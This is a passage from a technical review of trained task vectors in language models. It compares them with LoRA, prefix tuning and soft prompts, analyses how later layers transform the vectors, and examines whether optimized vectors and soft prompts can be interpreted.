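| Accuracy (%) | 92.89 | 91.63 | 85.67 |
| Numbers trained | 4,096 | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Training time (s) | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| Peak training memory (GB) | 43.56 | 43.65 | 43.65 |
| Inference time (s) | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| Peak inference memory (GB) | 16.36 | 16.37 | 16.31 |

The vector's small lead over LoRA is weak evidence that it is more accurate. All three accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 872, the size of SST-2's validation set. If the methods were tested on that set, the vector got 810 reviews right and LoRA got 799. A difference of 11 reviews is about one standard error, without counting the variation between training runs.

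The prefix is further behind, but it is a very weak version of prefix tuning. Li and Liang use ten positions by default and place them at every layer, which would take 160 times as many parameters in this model. Half of the 4,096 parameters are keys, which only determine how much attention each position gets, so 2,048 remain for what the heads output. If training involved exactly 4,096 parameters, it must have adjusted the prefix directly, without the feedforward network. Li and Liang found direct training unstable and slightly less accurate.

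LoRA is also much smaller here than usual, since people normally apply it to several matrices in every layer. The vector is at its normal size and in one of the early layers where it works best. The comparison shows that a vector makes good use of 4,096 parameters, but not how it compares with the other methods as people normally use them.

The methods differ little in time and memory. Most of the 16 gigabytes used at inference hold the model's own weights. LoRA takes an extra 8 milliseconds per example, but adding the trained update to the weight matrix would remove this delay without changing the model's size.

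Yang and colleagues did not compare the vector with a soft prompt. A single soft token would have been the most natural comparison because it has 4,096 parameters in this model, the same number as the vector.

### Why SST-2 is a weak test

Almost any method does well on SST-2. He and colleagues compared several methods on it and on three harder tasks. These were MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), the summarization task XSum, and translation from English into Romanian. One of their baselines, BitFit, trains only the model's bias vectors. A bias is a fixed vector that a layer adds to its output for every token and every input, so BitFit is the closest of these methods to an added task vector. Their results were:

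| Method | SST-2 (%) | MNLI (%) | XSum (ROUGE-2) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 94.6 | 87.6 | 21.9 | 37.3 |
| LoRA | 94.2 | 87.2 | 21.3 | 36.8 |
| Prefix tuning | 94.0 | 86.3 | 20.5 | 35.6 |
| Biases only | 93.7 | 84.7 | 17.3 | 26.4 |
| Soft prompt | not tested | not tested | 16.0 | 21.0 |

The four methods tested on SST-2 are within a point of each other there, but on translation, training only the biases scores about 11 points below full fine-tuning. A small parameter budget doesn't explain this. The biases, the soft prompt and a 30-position prefix each make up about 0.1% of the model, and the prefix scored 35.2. (The prefix in the table is larger, at 3.6%, and LoRA uses 7.2% on the last two tasks.)

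On this evidence, a fixed shift is enough to choose between two labels but not to write a good translation. This fits the analysis of the 30-position prefix, in which each query gets its own mixture of values. However, these models are small and old by current standards. Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts catch up with full fine-tuning as models grow to billions of parameters, so the soft prompt's low scores in particular may not hold for a model like Llama 3.1 8B.

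### Vectors and LoRA at normal size

More recent work has compared trained vectors with larger versions of LoRA. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer to improve step-by-step solutions to maths problems. They sampled several solutions to each problem and rewarded those with the correct final answer in a box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors total 131,072 numbers, whereas a rank-4 LoRA on the query and value matrices alone would have 1.7 million.

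They trained on either GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, or the harder MATH, and tested each result on both. These are mean accuracies in percent over the four combinations:

| Model | Untrained | Vectors | Rank-4 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.1 | 60.9 | 63.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 29.0 | 70.8 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 40.1 | 42.6 | 43.2 |
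| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49.3 | 67.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |

The vectors achieve most of the gain from full fine-tuning, which is impressive for answers that take many steps. LoRA is somewhat better, beating the vectors in 13 of the 16 comparisons. It scores lower than full fine-tuning in 9 of the 16, contrary to Sinii and colleagues' statement that it always closes the remaining gap.

Part of the gain again comes from formatting. Two of the untrained models score about 1%, probably partly because they rarely put their answers in a box. The Instruct version of Llama starts at 49.3%, so its improvement is better evidence of a change in problem solving. On that model, the vectors match both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues tried only a narrow range of training settings, so small differences between the methods may not be reliable.

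These results are stronger evidence for adding vectors at every layer and token than for using the standard task vector. The standard vector acts on one token at one layer, so it has much less opportunity to influence a long solution.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compares vectors with a LoRA of the same size, though in models that generate images and video. Both were meant to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning. On three of the four models, the difference was not statistically clear. On the fourth, the vectors recovered 111.9% of the gain and the LoRA 69.7%.

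Vectors did worse when the model had to learn something new. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning technique, teaches an image model to draw a particular person or object from a few pictures. For six fictional people, whose faces the model can't have known before, vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the likeness gained by DreamBooth LoRAs. A LoRA with the same number of parameters as the vectors recovered more than they did. This is what one would expect if a fixed vector can only draw on what a frozen model already contains, although recovering over two thirds of the gain suggests that the limit is not sharp.

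Making the vector depend on the input is another way to close the gap. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) trains small matrices that compute a shift from the activations, and reports average scores within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning with 0.04% of the parameters. The paper also compares a version that uses single fixed vectors with LoFiT and JoLA, two other very small methods. All three train between 0.001% and 0.005% of the parameters, and the paper reports the best average performance for the fixed-vector version. This comparison didn't include LoRA, so it doesn't settle how a fixed vector compares with LoRA.

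The LoRA baselines of Peng and colleagues and of Saglam and colleagues were too limited to add much to this comparison.

### Data and training stability

All these methods fit few parameters, so they can work with less data than full fine-tuning. Li and Liang found that prefix tuning did better than full fine-tuning on average when training data were scarce, and generalized better to tables and articles on new topics. Yang and colleagues' usual procedure would use about 870 labelled SST-2 reviews in total for training and validation. Sinii and colleagues used 8,790 problems from GSM8K or 12,000 from MATH, but needed only the final answers, not worked solutions.

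Prefix tuning seems to need extra structure to learn from limited data. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* that generating keys and values through a common network gives them a shared structure, which lets training estimate them from fewer examples. This is another reason to expect poor results from a small prefix trained directly, without such a network, on a few hundred reviews.

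A vector is also easier to initialize. If θ starts at zero, training begins from the model's original behavior. LoRA has the same property, because one of its two matrices starts at zero. A prefix can't start this way, because any finite key makes λ greater than zero, so even a prefix whose values are all zero reduces the output of every head that can see it. This may be part of why Li and Liang found direct training of the prefix very sensitive to initialization and learning rate.

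Training a vector still requires a suitable learning rate, which depends on the scale of the activations. LoRA has a similar setting, a fixed number that multiplies its update. When He and colleagues changed this number from 4 to 1 on XSum, ROUGE-2 fell from 21.3 to 20.8. This drop is about as large as many differences between methods, so tuning only one method can easily bias a comparison in its favour.

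### Serving many tasks at once

Li and Liang pointed out in 2021 that prefix tuning is well suited to running one copy of a model for many tasks or users, because each request in a batch can have its own prefix while the weights stay the same. They suggested training a separate prefix for each user on only that user's data, so that one user's data could not affect another user's prefix. At the time, they thought other lightweight methods could not handle batches that mixed tasks or users.

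Added vectors make mixed batches even easier. The server looks up the vector for each request and adds it to that request's hidden state, and the rest of the computation stays the same. A LoRA update merged into the weights applies to every request in the batch. Keeping the update separate allows mixed batches, but the server must multiply each request's activations by that request's own pair of small matrices at every adapted layer.

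The difference in storage becomes noticeable with many tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16-bit precision, a thousand vectors take about 8 MB, and a thousand 20-token soft prompts take 164 MB. A thousand 20-position prefixes take 2.6 GB, and a thousand rank-16 LoRA updates take 13.6 GB, nearly as much as the model. With ten tasks, all of these are small enough that a few points of accuracy would matter more.

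## How the network uses a trained vector

Training a vector by gradient descent doesn't show how the later layers turn it into an answer, so Yang, Cho and colleagues traced trained vectors through eight models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that the vectors act mostly through the OV circuits of attention heads, and that the later layers transform them almost linearly. Some heads clearly matter more than others. The claim about linearity is harder to assess because it rests on SST-2, where raising the scores of both labels may be enough.

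### The extra term in a head's output

Suppose that an attention head gives token *j* the weight $c_j$ and that *W* is its OV circuit, which determines what the head writes. In a prompt of *N* tokens, it writes the following into the last token's state:

$$a = \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j W h_j$$

Adding θ to the last token's state just before this layer replaces $h_N$ with $h_N + \theta$. If the attention weights stay the same, the new output is

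$$a' = \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} c_j W h_j + c_N W (h_N + \theta) = a + c_N W\theta$$

The head adds $W\theta$, a transformed copy of $\theta$, scaled by $c_N$, the last token's attention weight on itself. A head with $c_N = 0.9$ adds $0.9W\theta$, and a head that attends almost entirely to other tokens adds very little.

The formula leaves out two effects. Adding θ also changes the last token's query and key, and therefore the attention weights. The model also normalizes the hidden state before each attention layer, which rescales θ along with the rest of that state. Heads in later layers receive θ too.

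### Rebuilding the vector from OV circuits

To test how much these extra terms explain, Yang and colleagues pass θ through the OV circuit of every head after the injection point and add up the results:

$$\theta_{OV} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} W\theta$$

They rescale the sum to the length of θ and inject it at the middle layer in place of θ. They also add θ to the final hidden state to restore its direct effect on the output, though omitting this step makes almost no difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, $\theta_{OV}$ recovers much of the accuracy that the trained vector adds. It also works in four of the other seven models, but fails in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B.

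Even where it works, this procedure differs a lot from a normal run. It drops the factor $c_N$, so heads that barely attend to the last token count as much as heads that attend to it strongly. It also injects the sum before the heads that produced it, so their OV circuits transform it a second time. Yang and colleagues tried a more realistic version that adds each layer's share at that layer, but it was less accurate. They attribute this to hidden states having very different sizes at different layers. That may be right, but it leaves the less realistic version as the main evidence. That version shows that the summed OV outputs make a usable task vector, but not that the original vector works through them. Comparing the directions of $\theta_{OV}$ and $\theta$ would help, because the sum may work just by resembling $\theta$.

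Yang and colleagues tested the feedforward networks in a similar way, by giving each later network $\theta$ as its only input and summing the outputs. The sum recovered much less accuracy, and adding it to $\theta_{OV}$ did not improve accuracy. They conclude that the feedforward networks don't explain what $\theta_{OV}$ misses.

But this test doesn't suit the feedforward networks, because they are nonlinear. An OV circuit is linear, so its output for θ alone equals the change that θ causes: $W(h + \theta) - Wh = W\theta$. In a nonlinear network, the two can differ. For example, suppose the function is max(0, *x*), the hidden value is −10 and the vector is 10. The output for the vector alone is 10, but in the actual run the output is 0 both before and after the injection, so the vector changes nothing.

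In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found a larger role for the feedforward network. They used reinforcement learning to train a single vector for maths problems and added it to every token just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they bypassed that layer's attention by adding the vector after it, over half of the performance gain remained, which they attribute mainly to the feedforward network. Most of the rest of the gain came through the OV circuit of one head, without any change in where the head attended. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, bypassing attention preserved about 70% of the gain, and no single head explained the rest. These vectors had only one layer left to pass through, so feedforward networks may matter less for a vector added at a middle layer.

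### Which heads matter most

Yang and colleagues also gave every head after the injection layer a saliency score:

$$s = |a| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial a}\right|$$

Here *a* is the head's output at the last token with the vector in place, and *p* is the probability of the correct label. To a first approximation, setting the head's output to zero changes *p* by at most *s*.

They call the top 10% of these heads key heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, with the vector at layer 16, this is about 50 heads. In all eight models, setting the key heads' outputs to zero reduced accuracy far more than doing the same to a random 10%.

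The ablation is the most consistent result in their analysis of heads, but it doesn't show that the key heads respond to the vector. The score measures how much a head affects the answer, so a head that collects information about the review could score highly even if its output were the same without θ. A more direct test would be to rank heads by how much θ changes their outputs and then remove the top ones.

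The attention patterns fit the formula. Randomly chosen heads put much of their weight on the first token, a common pattern called an attention sink, in which the head often contributes little. Key heads put more weight on the last few tokens, so they probably have a larger $c_N$ and pass on more of θ. Yang and colleagues found this difference in every model when they averaged attention over the SST-2 test reviews.

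Most key heads are in the layers just after the injection, again in every model. Five of the eight models have a second, smaller group in the final layers. The exceptions are Llama 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Yi 34B.

### Early and late injection

To follow the vector further, Yang and colleagues injected it a quarter or three quarters of the way up the model, at layer 8 or 24 in Llama 3.1 8B. They then measured the last token's hidden state at each layer in three ways:

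- Logit-lens accuracy applies the unembedding to the intermediate state, as if the model stopped there, and checks the resulting prediction.
- Logit difference is the score of the correct label minus the score of the incorrect one.
- Task alignment is the average cosine similarity between the hidden state and the labels' rows of the unembedding.

Vectors injected early changed these measures only after several more layers, while vectors injected late changed them immediately. Yang and colleagues injected vectors at every second layer and found that the switch happens between layers 18 and 20. (The model is given as Llama 3.1 8B in the paper's text but as Llama 3 8B in the captions.) In the same layers, the model's ordinary in-context states also start to align with the labels.

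The switch between layers 18 and 20 may partly reflect the measures, because all three use the unembedding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the logit lens assumes an intermediate state is already in the format that the output layer uses. A vector at layer 8 could change the state in important ways without yet changing any label's score. The switch could therefore be the point where label information becomes readable, rather than where the model starts to use the vector differently.

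*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found a similar delay in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that also handles images and sound. Vectors for emotions worked best at layer 19, but the word for the emotion typically entered the model's top 50 candidates only at layer 23.

### Decoding the vectors into words

The unembedding can also decode the vector itself. These are some of the highest-scoring tokens for SST-2 vectors in six of the models:

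| Model | Early vector | Late vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | ync, flip, stress, hope | positive, negative |
| Llama 3 8B | tring, CCA, erk, bart | positive, negative |
| Llama 2 13B | negative, bin, ed, agg | negative, positive |
| Llama 3 70B | EventData, esteem, spath | negative, positive |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | fd, Reverse, inverted, Trait | constraint, registrations |
| Yi 34B | iency, oc, orating, Gap | Mpc, elf, izza, Parish |

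Early vectors mostly decode to unrelated tokens. Late ones decode to the labels in all the Llama models, but neither kind is readable in Qwen and Yi. Readability may also depend on the task. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) decoded directions that fine-tuning had added to a model's hidden states. Directions for cautious behaviour decoded to words related to caution at many layers between 20 and 29, but directions for other tasks were not readable.

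The readable late vectors favour both labels at once. This makes the model more likely to answer with one of them, but doesn't by itself help it choose between them.

A vector injected at an early layer can work well even if it decodes to nonsense. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested extracted vectors on 12 tasks in six models and found that even vectors with over 90% accuracy decoded to incoherent tokens. For countries and capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, injecting the vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy. Yet with a vector in place, the correct answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens no more than 7.8% of the time at any layer. The gap may partly reflect how the two were measured, since Nadaf accepts an answer anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the logit lens covers only the next one.

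*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. A measure based on the logit lens predicted which layers were good for steering, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.92. Each of these vectors was meant to promote a particular concept, so a good one should raise the scores of that concept's words. A capital-city vector has to produce a different word for each country, so there is less reason to expect it to decode to any particular answer.

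### A linear map from the injection to the output

Yang and colleagues suggest that early and late vectors work in basically the same way, and that early ones just need more layers to turn them towards the labels. To test this, they approximate everything between the injection and the final hidden state with one matrix. If $h_L$ is the final state without the vector and $h'_L$ is the final state with it, the hypothesis is

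$$h'_L - h_L \approx W_{TV}\,\theta$$

with the same $W_{TV}$ for every prompt. They fit this matrix by least squares with a penalty on large entries, using prompts from SST-2.

They cannot fit it from θ alone. If every prompt receives the same vector, the data contain no information about what happens to vectors in other directions. Let $\bar b$ be the average change in the final state and *k* the strength of the penalty. With *n* prompts, the best fit is

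$$W_{TV} = \frac{n}{k + n\|\theta\|^2}\, \bar b\, \theta^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, so multiplying any row of the unembedding by it gives a multiple of θ. Using it to construct a new task vector would only give the original again. Yang and colleagues therefore add different random noise to θ for each prompt. The noise is half as long as θ.

From the fitted matrix, they construct a new vector:

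$$\hat\theta \propto W_{TV}^\top (u_{\text{pos}} + u_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $u_{\text{pos}}$ and $u_{\text{neg}}$ are the unembedding rows for the two labels. According to the map, this vector should raise the sum of the two labels' scores more than any other vector of the same length. Injecting it in place of the trained vector θ gave about the same accuracy at most layers, and results were similar in the other models.

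This is impressive for such a simple approximation of so many layers. But the formula for $\hat\theta$ treats the two labels identically and doesn't depend on which reviews are positive. If $\hat\theta$ works as well as the trained vector, then on SST-2 a vector may mainly need to make the model answer "positive" or "negative". The model can choose between them from the review without the vector's help. Also, each noisy vector still contains all of θ, so $\hat\theta$ could be quite similar to θ. Their cosine similarity would show how independent this test is.

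A second experiment fits another matrix, $W_{HS}$, that predicts the whole final state from the intermediate state with the vector added. Decoding after applying this matrix gave much higher accuracy than decoding the intermediate state directly. This is good evidence that a linear map can extract sentiment from the intermediate state, but the layers could still be nonlinear. If one linear map described the layers for all inputs, $W_{HS}$ and $W_{TV}$ would have the same effect on θ, so comparing them would be a simple additional test.

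### Too few probes for the theorem

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the fitted matrix. It applies if the number of noisy vectors, or probes, satisfies

$$n \ge C_0\, d \log\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

where $C_0$ is an unspecified constant and the result holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For *d* = 4,096, δ = 0.05 and $C_0 = 1$, this requires about 49,000 probes. The experiment used one probe for each SST-2 prompt, and the setup allows at most 1,000 prompts. For 1,000 probes to be enough, $C_0$ would have to be about 0.02.

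The 1,000 probes can't determine the whole matrix because they span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, leaving at least 3,096 unmeasured. In this case, the upper bound on the error is at least as large as the norm of the true matrix, so a matrix of zeros would also meet it.

Even 49,000 probes would not make the stated bound useful. Ignoring the penalty, its denominator is positive only if

$$n > 16\, C_2^2\, d^2 \log\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

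where $C_2$ is another unspecified constant. With $C_2 = 1$, this is about 3.2 billion probes. A sharper proof might need far fewer, but no proof could recover directions that the probes never covered.

The experiment can still succeed without the theorem, because the map only has to be accurate in the few directions that affect the two labels. As an empirical check, Yang and colleagues used the fitted map to predict how much the label scores would differ between $\hat\theta$ and θ at each of 32 injection layers. Larger predicted differences went with lower accuracy for $\hat\theta$, with a correlation of −0.49. The map therefore has some predictive value, but it explains only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy.

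### Rotation and stretch

To compare early and late layers, Yang and colleagues split the fitted matrix into a product of two matrices, $W_{TV} = Q\Sigma$. $Q$ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so it changes a vector's direction but not its length. $\Sigma$ stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular directions.

For example, suppose that hidden states have two numbers and that the unembedding reads the label scores from the first. An early vector is (0, 1), so it decodes to something unrelated. The later layers turn it into (2, 0):

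$$W_{TV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rotation alone gives (1, 0), which points towards the labels, and the stretch doubles it to (2, 0). A late vector might start at (1, 0) and need only the stretch.

The fitted matrices show this pattern. Applying only the rotation made the vectors much better aligned with the labels, particularly the early vectors, which then decoded to task-related words. The cosine similarity between θ and *Q*θ also rose with depth, so later vectors were rotated less. The other models gave similar results.

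Any vector that works should show much of this pattern. Training chooses θ to raise the label scores at the output, so the average change in the final state should point towards the labels, and a matrix fitted to those changes has to rotate θ roughly in that direction. The rotation also has to disappear towards the end of the network, because a vector added after the last layer reaches the unembedding unchanged. The more informative result is that effective early vectors initially point in other directions. Yang and colleagues attribute the rotation mainly to attention heads, but the fitted matrix covers all the later layers together and can't separate the heads' contribution from that of the feedforward networks.

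Rotation may also explain why Nadaf could not read extracted vectors. He tried correcting hidden states before decoding them, but only by rescaling and shifting each coordinate separately, which can't undo a rotation. Correcting them with a full matrix might have made more of the vectors readable.

### Whether every query gets the same shift

The linear hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that for any prompt, the effect is proportional to the vector, so doubling θ doubles the change in the output. The second is that the effect is the same for every prompt. The first can be true without the second. A head's extra term, $c_N W\theta$, is proportional to θ if the attention weights stay fixed, but $c_N$ varies from prompt to prompt.

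If both claims were exactly true, θ would change every final state by the same amount, $W_{TV}\theta$. This shift could only move the threshold between the two labels, as a vector added after the last layer would.

That might be enough for SST-2. One could check this with the same baseline as for late vectors, which applies the best threshold to the model's original score differences. If the baseline's accuracy is close to the trained vector's, the linear account could be complete for this task. If it is much lower, the vector also changes how the model judges reviews.

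The logit difference offers another check for a uniform shift. If a vector raises the score of "positive" by 2 relative to "negative" for every review, the correct label's lead grows by 2 for positive reviews and shrinks by 2 for negative ones. SST-2 has about as many of each, so the average lead should hardly change. Yang and colleagues report that their vectors move their hidden-state measures towards the in-context values. A clear rise in the average logit difference would be evidence against a uniform shift, unless it came from the final normalization, which can enlarge all score differences.

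To measure how uniform the effect of their maths vectors was, Sinii and colleagues compared the change in each token's hidden state with the average change at each later layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine similarity was at least 0.8 one layer after the injection, then declined but stayed above 0.3, and rose again towards the output. At a cosine of 0.3, only about 9% of the change's squared length lies along the average direction, so the effect in the middle of the network depends heavily on the token. The rise near the output gives some support to Yang and colleagues, whose map describes only the final state.

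The results also partly support the idea that vectors at different layers work in a similar way. The average changes they caused at the output had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, except for the last layer's, which had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. The last layer's vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt without any vector gave about three quarters of the same gain in accuracy.

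Yang and colleagues do all their propagation analysis on SST-2. A much better test would be a task where a uniform shift should fail, perhaps producing antonyms. Suppose the model without a vector tends to repeat the word it is given. To make it answer "hot" with "cold" and "cold" with "hot", a vector would have to raise "cold" relative to "hot" for the first query and do the opposite for the second, which no uniform shift can do. If a trained vector succeeds on many such pairs, fitting $W_{TV}$ on them would show how much of its effect a single linear map misses.

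## Whether optimized vectors stay interpretable

An extracted task vector is part of what a model computed from its demonstrations, so researchers can study it to learn about in-context learning. A trained vector may not correspond to anything the model computes from demonstrations. How informative it is depends on whether its contents can be read, whether training finds the same vector each time, and whether it affects the model as demonstrations do. A vector can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, vectors trained for SST-2 at late layers of Llama models decode to "positive" and "negative", but this doesn't show that demonstrations produce a similar vector.

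### Splitting a vector into features

Decoding with the unembedding describes a vector only in terms of output words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes it in terms of internal features instead. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a few active features out of many thousands:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

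The function σ sets weak and negative entries to zero, so only a few entries of *f* remain active. Each feature's direction is a fixed column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and researchers guess the feature's meaning from the texts that activate it most. Ideally, an antonym vector would consist almost entirely of a feature for "an antonym comes next".

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, tried this on task vectors extracted from Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers. The SAE produced more than ten active features per vector on average. Most were unrelated to the task, and the vectors rebuilt from these features worked noticeably worse than the originals.

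Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found two reasons for such failures. They studied a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B, computed as the average difference between hidden states on contrasting prompts. One reason is that this vector is much shorter than an ordinary hidden state, so the encoder's bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ dominates its output. The most active feature had an activation of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for a vector of zeros, so the steering vector contributed only about 6. Four of the five most active features were the same for both vectors.

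Making the vector longer doesn't solve this. Ordinary hidden states share a large constant component, which the SAE's biases learn to cancel. Subtracting one state from another removes that component, but the biases still correct for it.

The other reason is that SAE features can't have negative weights. About half of the features active on the contrasting prompts were more active on the non-corrigible prompts, so an accurate description of the vector would give them negative weights. The SAE gives them zero, and may also activate an unrelated feature that points in roughly the opposite direction. In one case, the vector had a strong negative component along a feature that was active on non-corrigible prompts. The SAE instead activated a nearly opposite feature (cosine similarity −0.82) that was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

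A trained task vector probably has both problems, because it is also a shift added to a hidden state. For steering vectors, Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on the two sets of hidden states separately and subtracting the results. One could similarly compare $f(h + \theta)$ with $f(h)$ for a trained vector. This keeps the constant component and lets features decrease as well as increase, though $h + \theta$ may still be unlike the states the SAE was trained on.

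### Training a readable vector

Kharlapenko and colleagues get around the encoder by training the feature weights directly. They start from the weights *w* that the SAE assigns to an extracted vector. The decoder turns these into a vector $v_w$, which they add at the arrow in prompts without demonstrations. They then minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log p(y \mid x, v_w) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The second term pushes unneeded weights to zero. Training uses 24 labelled pairs and takes about 40 seconds per task in Gemma 1 2B. It removed 50% to 80% of the active features in versions of Gemma and Phi-3 with up to 9 billion parameters, while preserving the vector's effect on the loss.

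Despite its name, "task vector cleaning" trains a new task vector that can use only a few SAE features. So an optimized vector can be fairly readable if the training loss rewards this. We learn less from this method about what the extracted vector contained. The new vector often achieves a lower loss than the extracted one, so training must have changed more than the irrelevant parts.

Many of the remaining features make sense. One antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the second word of the pair. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. Adding just one of them at the arrow usually helped with one task or a group of related tasks. Translation tasks shared a general translation feature and seemed to need another to specify the language.

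The filtered chart makes the features look more specific than they are. Kharlapenko and colleagues rescaled the effects, set those below 0.2 to zero, and left out features that had little effect on any task. In the unfiltered results, which they also published, each vector has a few features that clearly help its own task and many with weaker, less specific effects.

### Soft prompts that read as a different task

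Soft prompts have the same format as text embeddings, so they might seem easier to read than task vectors. The obvious method is to replace each trained embedding with the nearest real token. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the resulting text can be almost arbitrary. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, with an extra penalty on the distance from a text of their choice:

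$$\mathcal{L}(p) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(p) + \gamma\, \frac{\|p - e\|^2}{n}$$

Here *p* is the soft prompt, *e* contains the embeddings of the chosen text, and *n* is the number of tokens. The 62 chosen texts were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences. On SST-2, the penalty reduced average accuracy only from 92.4% to 91.9%, and the decoded prompts had a 98% word overlap with the chosen texts. A soft prompt that classifies sentiment could therefore decode to an instruction for a different task.

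This works because each token is the nearest one for a whole region of the embedding space, and training can find a good prompt in almost any sequence of these regions. Finding one was harder with only four tokens, where the overlap fell below 60%, and easier in larger models. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for misleading text, so a normal soft prompt may still decode to something relevant, but the decoded text is very weak evidence of what the prompt does. The same caution applies to decoding a task vector at an early layer, since later layers can change its direction.

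*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) adds that using the decoded text as a prompt loses all the gain from training the soft prompt. It suggests that soft prompts may be hard to read because they lie far from every real token, in parts of the embedding space that the model's training didn't cover.

### Asking a model to describe the prompt

More recent methods use a language model to describe the soft prompt as a whole. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, introduced one called InSPEcT. It works as follows:

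1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save its hidden states at one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists descriptions of other classification tasks and ends with placeholder tokens.
3. Replace the placeholders' hidden states with the saved ones and let the model continue the text.

In Llama 2 7B Chat, this produced descriptions such as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The descriptions were generally more accurate for soft prompts that performed better or had more tokens, so a task vector at a single position might be harder to describe this way. Because the list of examples already indicates a classification task, the useful information in each description is mainly the topic and the labels.

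InSPEcT can sometimes reveal shortcuts. In SNLI, certain words are correlated with certain labels, so a model can use them to predict labels without comparing the two sentences. Ramati and colleagues prompted the model to describe the features the soft prompt used, and the descriptions included such words more often after training than before. When a description included one of these words, the model's predictions also tended to overuse the associated label.

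The method depends heavily on which layers the states come from and go to. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, report that most pairs of layers produce nonsense, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 pairs to try. They instead fine-tuned a copy of that model to translate soft prompts into text. For classification, they built 5,500 small datasets, trained a soft prompt on each, and used each dataset's list of labels as the correct translation. On held-out datasets, the translator recovered 80% of the labels, while InSPEcT recovered none.

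A second translator covered more general tasks. When Kongsomjit and colleagues used its descriptions as ordinary prompts, the descriptions retained an average of 32% of the soft prompts' performance. This is a real improvement over earlier decoding methods, but the descriptions still don't capture most of what makes the soft prompts useful.

The translator also has a weakness that this test would not detect. It learns to output a dataset's official description, regardless of how the soft prompt solves the task. If a prompt relied on a shortcut in SNLI, the "correct" translation would still be an instruction to compare the sentences. The translator could produce that instruction just by recognizing the dataset, and it would work well as a prompt without revealing the shortcut.

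### Similar vectors from repeated training

A readable vector would be less informative if each training run produced a different one. Yang and colleagues trained five middle-layer vectors for each of seven tasks and compared all 35 by cosine similarity. Vectors for the same task were more similar to each other than to vectors for other tasks, and these clusters were tighter in Llama 2 7B and 13B than in Llama 3 8B and 3.1 8B. Two random 4,096-dimensional vectors typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so even moderate similarity is well above chance.

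The main exception to the separation between tasks was SNLI and RTE. Both ask whether one sentence follows from another, and in this setup both use the labels "true" and "false". To test what the vectors share, Yang and colleagues applied the SNLI vector to the other tasks:

| Task | Accuracy with the SNLI vector (%) |
|---|---|
| RTE | 46.21 |
| Capital | 1.30 |
| Capitalize | 0.67 |
| SST-2 | 0.00 |
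| TREC | 0.00 |
| Antonym | 0.00 |

Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that transfer depends on shared labels. The RTE score is stronger evidence for this than it may seem, because guessing between two labels would score about 50%. The vector evidently makes the model answer "true" or "false", but shows no sign of helping it choose correctly. If the vector contained a general instruction to compare the sentences, the model should have done better than chance.

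The similarity between the SNLI and RTE vectors is harder to interpret because the two tasks share a question as well as labels. A cleaner test would train one SNLI vector with the labels "true" and "false" and another with, say, "yes" and "no". If the vectors mostly represent labels, these two should be less similar to each other than the SNLI and RTE vectors are.

### Adding two trained vectors

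Yang and colleagues also tested whether trained vectors can be combined. They trained one vector to translate English into French (dog → chien) and another to turn masculine nouns into feminine ones (actor → actress). They added the two vectors and tested the sum on the combined task, translating masculine English nouns into feminine French ones (actor → actrice). The sum did substantially better than either the query alone or a prompt with demonstrations of the combined task.

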